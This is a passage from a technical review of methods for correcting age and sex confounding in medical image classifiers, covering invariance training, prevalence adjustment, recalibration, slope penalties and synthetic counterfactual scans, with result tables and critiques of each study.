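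The table shows two gaps between the groups, in percentage points. The error gap is the difference in error rates among people with the same true outcome. The risk gap is the difference in how far each group's average predicted risk is from its true share of positive cases.

| Task | Error gap: ordinary | Error gap: marginal | Error gap: class-conditional | Risk gap: ordinary | Risk gap: marginal | Risk gap: class-conditional |
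|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 28 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 23 | 15 |
| High-level occupation | 5 | 31 | 3 | 22 | 44 | 23 |
| Violent crime in a community | 20 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 55 | 29 |
| Credit default | 8 | 14 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Reoffending | 15 | 11 | 4 | 13 | 24 | 20 |
| X-ray: fluid in the lungs | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

On the tabular data, marginal invariance widened the error gap in four of the five tasks and lowered the AUROC by 7 to 19 points. Class-conditional invariance lowered the AUROC by at most 3 points and narrowed the error gap on every dataset except the crime data, where the test set had only 400 rows.

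The good results for class-conditional invariance on tabular data are less reliable than they look. The average error gaps are 8 points for the income task and 4 for reoffending, but the individual training runs listed in an appendix have gaps of 41 to 48 points for income and about 12 for reoffending. For ordinary training and marginal invariance, the individual runs agree with the averages.

On the X-rays, marginal invariance halved the error gap and lowered the AUROC by about one point. This does not contradict the theory, because prevalence differed between men and women by only 10 percentage points for fluid in the lungs and 8 for an enlarged heart, and a classifier with an AUROC of about 84% already makes more errors than that. The method also did not remove all of the sex information.

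The error gaps also depended on the strength of the removal. At a medium setting, the marginal version had gaps of only 2 points and 1 point, as small as those of the strongest class-conditional version. At the strongest setting, the marginal version's gaps rose to 5 points. A likely explanation is that the ordinary network flagged men, who had the higher prevalence, too often. Removing some of the information about sex would have corrected this, and removing more would have made the network flag men too rarely.

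The predicted risks did become less accurate on the X-rays. With ordinary training, the average predicted risk of fluid in the lungs was correct for women and about 1 point too low for men. With marginal invariance, it was 7 points too high for women and 3 too low for men. Class-conditional invariance reduced these errors only to 5 and 2 points.

Ordinary training gave small risk gaps only on the income and X-ray tasks, where sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the network's representation. In the other four tasks, the network could not identify the group well enough to adjust its predictions. This supports the advice in *No Fair Lunch* to give a network the patient's age if prevalence really differs with age and age cannot be predicted well from the scan.

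### When removal can help

The proof by Jones and colleagues rules out a benefit from removal only when the training and test data have the same distribution. To find out when removal helps if the distributions differ, they trained networks on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They grouped patients by sex, race, skin type or age (split at 60). They then altered one group's training data by removing half of its patients, labelling half as healthy, or blurring half of their images, and tested the networks on unaltered data. The experiment took 660 training runs.

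Adversarial training improved accuracy for the affected group when the images were blurred and a network could easily recognise the group. It gave little benefit for the other two alterations. Where the group was hard to recognise, removing group information made diagnosis worse for both groups, perhaps because the signs of group and disease overlapped. A class-conditional method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) showed the same pattern. These results suggest that removing sex information, which networks recognise easily in brain scans, is more promising than removing age information, because the signs of age overlap with those of Alzheimer's.

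Adversarial training helped more on Müller and Berens's reversed X-rays, but their training images linked sex to the diagnosis much more strongly than removing half of one group's patients does. Removing age or sex information is more likely to help when the shortcut is that strong.

In their proof, Jones and colleagues also assume that a model trained in the ordinary way does not use information that does not help with the diagnosis. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when there is too little training data, and that removal might then help even without a change in distribution. They doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets, but many brain-imaging studies have only a few hundred patients.

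Ordinary networks encode more demographic information than they need. In the X-ray test set, the correct diagnosis of fluid in the lungs would predict a person's sex with an AUROC of about 55%, while a probe on the ordinary representation reached 98%. Class-conditional training removed most of the excess and lowered the AUROC for the diagnosis by only about half a point. Parikh and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for the least demographic information that still allows accurate and fair diagnosis, rather than none. They see no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional invariance, and advise against marginal invariance unless prevalence is nearly equal between groups.

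The case for removing age or sex information is strongest when its link to diagnosis comes only from recruitment, as it probably does for age in the HIV study. Lower accuracy on the original dataset is then acceptable, because age would not help in the same way in a clinic. Researchers should still rebalance the data first or remove age information separately within each diagnostic group, because making the model's features independent of age across an unbalanced dataset would distort the signs of disease. Neither step corrects for differences in severity that arise when doctors diagnose one group later than another.

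In dementia studies, the link between age and diagnosis usually comes partly from biology and partly from recruitment. Jones and colleagues leave it to disease experts to judge whether a link is spurious. For dementia, those experts would also need to know how common the disease is at each age in the clinic that will use the classifier, and they cannot learn this from the training data.

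## Corrections that keep some age and sex information

A clinic that knows how common a disease is at each age can give the network the patient's age, then correct the predicted risk for the difference between the training data and its own patients. It therefore doesn't need a network that ignores age. Other methods change how a network's errors depend on age, or add synthetic scans of the kinds of people missing from the training data.

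### Adjusting the predicted risk

Let r be the network's predicted risk for a patient of age a, π<sub>a</sub> the prevalence at that age in the training data, and π\*<sub>a</sub> the prevalence in the clinic. The adjusted risk r\* satisfies

r\* / (1 − r\*) = [r / (1 − r)] × [π\*<sub>a</sub> / (1 − π\*<sub>a</sub>)] / [π<sub>a</sub> / (1 − π<sub>a</sub>)].

The formula divides out the odds of disease in the training data and multiplies by the odds in the clinic. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to derive the version with a single prevalence for everyone. In this derivation, the evidence from the scan stays the same and only the odds before the scan change.

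The table applies the formula to the 80/20 example, first with 50% prevalence in both age groups and then for a clinic where 10% of people over 70 and 2% of younger people are ill.

| Age | Marker | Risk learned in training | Risk at equal prevalence | Risk in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | Present | 90% | 70% | 21% |
| Over 70 | Absent | 63% | 30% | 4.5% |
| 70 or under | Present | 37% | 70% | 4.5% |
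| 70 or under | Absent | 10% | 30% | 0.9% |

The adjustment changes only how much age counts as evidence of disease. As with rebalancing, the network can still use age to interpret the size of the hippocampus.

The formula assumes that, at any given age, patients' scans look the same in both cohorts, and so do healthy people's. The proof by Asiaee and Aryan requires the same condition, which a new scanner or earlier diagnosis would break. The formula also can't make up for signs of disease that the network never learned because age was an easier cue.

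The predicted risks must also be accurate to begin with, and those of neural networks often aren't. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* therefore refits the network's outputs on validation images, using the prevalence weights that Castro and colleagues suggest for training. Across 24 tasks with two possible answers, covering several kinds of medical image including MRI, this reduced wrong decisions by 25% on average. It still worked when the prevalence estimates were slightly off. The researchers created the new prevalences by resampling held-out images from the same datasets, and they adjusted for one overall prevalence, not a different one at each age.

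A clinic may not know its own prevalence by age. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) estimates it from patients without confirmed diagnoses. The method alternates between adjusting the predicted risks and using them to update the estimated prevalence, which can change differently above and below 60, or in men and women. The paper's medical experiment used hospital records, not images. With scans, a change of scanner that raised everyone's predicted risk could be mistaken for a rise in prevalence.

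### Prevalence calibration

Kina and Petersen use the same adjustment to correct shortcuts. Ordinary training tends to match each group's predicted risks to that group's prevalence in the training data. If the groups differ in prevalence only because of how participants were recruited, the risks will be too high in one group and too low in the other. Prevalence calibration adjusts the risks in both groups to the same prevalence, as in the middle column of risks above. Kina and Petersen do this after training by fitting a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighting patients and controls equally.

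They tested it on diagnosing a collapsed lung from chest X-rays. The shortcut was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the training data, 75% of patients had a drain and 75% of controls did not. On test images where only the controls had drains, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 23%, and recalibration raised this to 73%. On images where only the patients had drains, recalibration lowered the AUROC from over 99% to 73%.

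Recalibration preserves the ranking of people within each group and only moves the groups relative to each other. It could work here because the network had learned real signs of a collapsed lung as well as the shortcut. The method does not require changing the encoder, so it also suits pretrained encoders that researchers cannot retrain.

With one such encoder, MedImageInsight, the AUROC rose from 64% to 89% on the reversed images but fell from 90% to 73% on the others. The much higher score on the reversed images suggests the correction went too far and made a drain count as evidence against disease. The test set contained only 100 X-rays, so the exact figures are uncertain.

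Recalibration requires knowing at diagnosis which group each patient belongs to, which is easy for age and sex. Kina and Petersen also propose a penalty that needs this information only during training. It makes the average predicted risk equal across groups, separately among patients and among controls. Both methods outperformed the existing corrections that Kina and Petersen tried. However, recalibrating a network already trained with the penalty made it slightly worse, and they could not explain why. They tested neither method on brain scans.

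### Flattening the trend in errors with age

Age has no natural groups, so Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, penalise a trend instead. They first train a network for one pass through the data and calculate its error for each image:

g<sub>i</sub> = |p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>|

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the predicted risk and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for patients and 0 for controls. In two collections of chest X-rays, the average error changed almost linearly with age, with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. At older ages, errors were smaller among people with the disease and larger among people without it. A network that uses old age as a sign of disease would produce this pattern.

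In the 80/20 example, the risks learned in training give an average error of 0.71 for healthy people over 70 and 0.18 for younger healthy people. The method tries to change this difference. With the equal-prevalence risks, the average error is 0.42 for both groups.

For each batch of images, the software fits a line, g ≈ α<sub>y</sub> + β<sub>y</sub>z, separately for each diagnosis, where z is age rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

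L = L<sub>disease</sub> + λ (C<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub>² + C<sub>1</sub>β<sub>1</sub>²).

The penalty is zero when neither line slopes. Two refinements make it more stable:

- Images far from the overall trend count for less when the software fits the line. After the first pass, it measures each image's distance from the trend and the typical distance for that diagnosis. An image three times as far away as is typical gets a weight of one third.
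- C<sub>y</sub> measures how widely the ages in the batch vary. It is 0 if everyone is the same age, about 1/3 if ages are spread evenly, and 1 if half the people are at each extreme. A batch with little variation in age therefore has little influence.

For a healthy person, the error equals the predicted risk, and for a patient it equals 1 minus the risk. The method therefore resembles Kina and Petersen's training penalty, but it uses a straight-line trend instead of two groups. The network can still represent age and use it in ways that don't produce such a trend, which avoids some of the harm of full invariance.

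Kurian and colleagues tested the method on detecting an enlarged heart in the MIMIC dataset and fluid around the lungs in the CheXpert dataset. They drew training and test sets that differed increasingly in age. They describe the training sets as becoming younger and the test sets older, but their sampling formula would do the opposite, so the direction is unclear.

The table shows how much the odds of a positive result changed per decade of age, averaged over people with and without the disease. Lower values are better.

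| Method | Heart: no age shift | Heart: moderate | Heart: strong | Fluid: no age shift | Fluid: moderate | Fluid: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Equal numbers at each age in every batch | 30.9% | 36.1% | 38.0% | 12.3% | 12.7% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial training | 21.7% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 17.6% |
| More weight to people misclassified at first | 24.2% | 28.3% | 30.3% | 11.8% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
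| More weight to the worst-served age group | 21.3% | 28.6% | 35.9% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Slope penalty | 17.7% | 21.3% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% |

Under the strongest shift, adversarial training was no better than ordinary training for an enlarged heart, while the slope penalty kept much of its advantage. If 20% of healthy 60-year-olds got a false alarm, a 32% increase in the odds by age 70 would raise that to about 25%, and a 23.5% increase would raise it to just under 24%. Compared with ordinary training, the slope penalty lowered the AUROC by only 0.3 points for an enlarged heart and 0.2 for fluid.

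The comparison favours the new method because success is measured by the slope of errors against age within each diagnosis, which is almost exactly what the penalty minimises. The adversarial network used gradient reversal with squared error, the loss that Adeli and colleagues had found to hide age poorly. The experiment also lacks a comparison with proper rebalancing, because sampling equal numbers at each age doesn't break the link between age and diagnosis.

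The two refinements, the weights and the adjustment for age variation, mattered less than the penalty itself. For an enlarged heart, the average over the three shifts was 20.8% with both, 21.3% without the weights and 22.8% without the adjustment.

A straight line also misses some patterns, such as errors that are largest in both the youngest and the oldest people, where the slope could be zero. Some trends are real, such as the fall in specificity with age in the CT study of the medial temporal lobe, and flattening them could do the same harm as class-conditional invariance.

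The method needs everyone's age during training but not at diagnosis, and it needs a range of ages among both patients and controls. Kurian and colleagues used no brain scans, and each test set came from the same dataset as its training set.

### Synthetic scans that break the link

All of these methods work poorly if the training data contain no young patients or healthy old people. Synthetic scans could supply the missing cases. Xia, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Augmentation*, used a generator that takes a slice of a brain scan and a target age and produces a picture of the same brain at that age. They assumed that changing the age left the diagnosis unchanged, so they still counted an aged picture of a patient as a patient.

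To test whether this could correct a shortcut, they built a training set from ADNI in which every patient was 60 to 75 and every control was 75 to 90. They took the 50 patient images and 50 control images that were hardest to classify, and generated synthetic versions with the patients older and the controls younger. The software adjusted each target age in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, then retrained the classifier on the real and synthetic images together. The table shows accuracy on real slices.

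| Training | Controls, 60–75 | Controls, 75–90 | Patients, 60–75 | Patients, 75–90 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 40.9% | 81.6% | 95.1% | 45.7% | 67.0% |
| More weight to misclassified images | 50.5% | 88.4% | 85.5% | 40.7% | 67.9% |
| Synthetic images, random ages | 60.7% | 85.3% | 81.1% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Synthetic images, hardest ages | 73.1% | 83.4% | 81.5% | 75.8% | 79.0% |

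Extra weighting hardly helped, because the biased set had no young controls or old patients to upweight. But the generators had been trained on the full training set, which did include such people, so the classifier indirectly received information that Xia and colleagues had withheld from it. Researchers who had only the biased data could not have done the same. The test images also came from ADNI, so the result does not extend to an unseen cohort.

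In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) created a link between sex and fluid around the lungs in a set of chest X-rays. They trained several kinds of generator on the same biased data, then added one synthetic X-ray for each real one to cancel the link. The table shows the AUROC on unbiased test data for one generator, which edits real X-rays according to a causal graph.

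| Share of men who are healthy and of women who are ill | Real images only | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| 90% | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| 95% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 50.3% | 52.7% |

The gain was at most 2.5 points, and when sex completely determined the diagnosis, the classifier still performed close to chance. A generator trained without images of men with the disease cannot separate the image differences due to sex from those due to the disease.

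Ibrahim and colleagues also tested classifiers on X-rays from a dataset not used in training. When only 10% of the training images had labels, the same kind of synthetic data raised the AUROC on this dataset from 87.3% to 89.7%.

Their method requires a correct causal graph. One alternative generator treated the link between age and disease as working in both directions, so turning a patient into a healthy person also tended to make them younger. This strengthened the association between age and disease in the synthetic data. In an experiment with coloured digits, reversing the arrows in the graph removed the causal generator's advantage.

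Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2021) describe a dilemma in *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*. The generator must separate age from disease, which the classifier failed to do. A generator that learns ageing from healthy people in other data avoids the biased data, but tends to erase signs of a disease absent from its training. Their solution, CounterSynth, only warps the original scan smoothly, changing the shape of the brain but not the brightness of its tissue.

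Pombo and colleagues trained CounterSynth on 15,000 people from UK Biobank and the classifiers on 15,000 others. One task was to recognise people with many white matter hyperintensities, bright spots linked to disease of the small blood vessels. They report that CounterSynth did better than CF-Net on this task, overall and in the worst-served groups. Warping suits this task because the spots differ from healthy tissue in brightness. Alzheimer's would be harder, since a warp meant to alter age could also alter the shrinkage caused by the disease. *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation* also compares the synthetic ageing with real later scans from a second cohort, OASIS-3, but does not test the classifiers on that cohort.

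Synthetic scans are difficult to check because nobody can see how a person's brain would have looked at another age or as the other sex. Researchers often use a classifier to check whether the intended change is visible. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues tested this check in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, using simulated brain scans for which they knew the right answer. The classifier detected the intended change in 98% of one generator's images and 84% of another's, yet the second generator made the change more accurately and altered less of the rest of the brain. A generator could therefore pass the usual check while adding new cues that a classifier trained on its images could learn.

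### Artemis

In *Artemis*, Dai, Du and colleagues (2026) adjust for age, sex or education separately in each brain region, because ageing affects some regions more than others. Their data are brain networks that combine functional connectivity with the strength of the white-matter connections between regions.

For each region i, a small network turns the person's demographic data d and a learned code for the region into a list of numbers, c<sub>i</sub>. Artemis subtracts the running average of that list over the training participants, B<sub>i</sub>, and calculates a gate:

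g<sub>i</sub> = σ(W(c<sub>i</sub> − B<sub>i</sub>) + b)

The function σ keeps every value between 0 and 1. Artemis multiplies the region's measurements by these values, which can weaken some of the measurements. It then passes the result to a graph network, which combines information from connected regions. The table shows accuracy with and without the gates.

| Data | Task | No gates | Same adjustment in every region | Artemis |
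|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 338 people | Mild cognitive impairment | 63.4% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Human Connectome Project, 999 people | Sex | 58.8% | 78.4% | 86.7% |
| OASIS, 1,324 people | Three stages of dementia | 50.1% | 52.6% | 57.9% |

These gains are not good evidence that Artemis removes confounding. The gates depend on the person's age and sex, so the graph network can recover both from the measurements it receives. Training rewards only accurate diagnosis, with no penalty for using age as a shortcut. In ADNI, where impairment was more common at older ages, knowing the person's age could alone have raised accuracy. The network without gates did not receive age or sex.

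Dai and colleagues base the method on a standard formula for causal adjustment:

P(y | do(X)) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(y | X, d) P(d)

It averages the predicted risk over the ages in the population. In the 80/20 example, anyone with the marker would get the average of 90% and 37%, about 64%, whatever their age. Artemis doesn't calculate this average. After training, B<sub>i</sub> is constant, so subtracting it shifts the gate by the same amount for everyone, and the prediction still depends on the person's age.

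Artemis needs the demographic data at diagnosis as well as in training. Dai and colleagues cross-validated it within each cohort but did not test it on an unseen cohort or an age-matched test set. A fairer comparison would give the plain graph network the same demographic data and test both networks on patients and controls of the same age.
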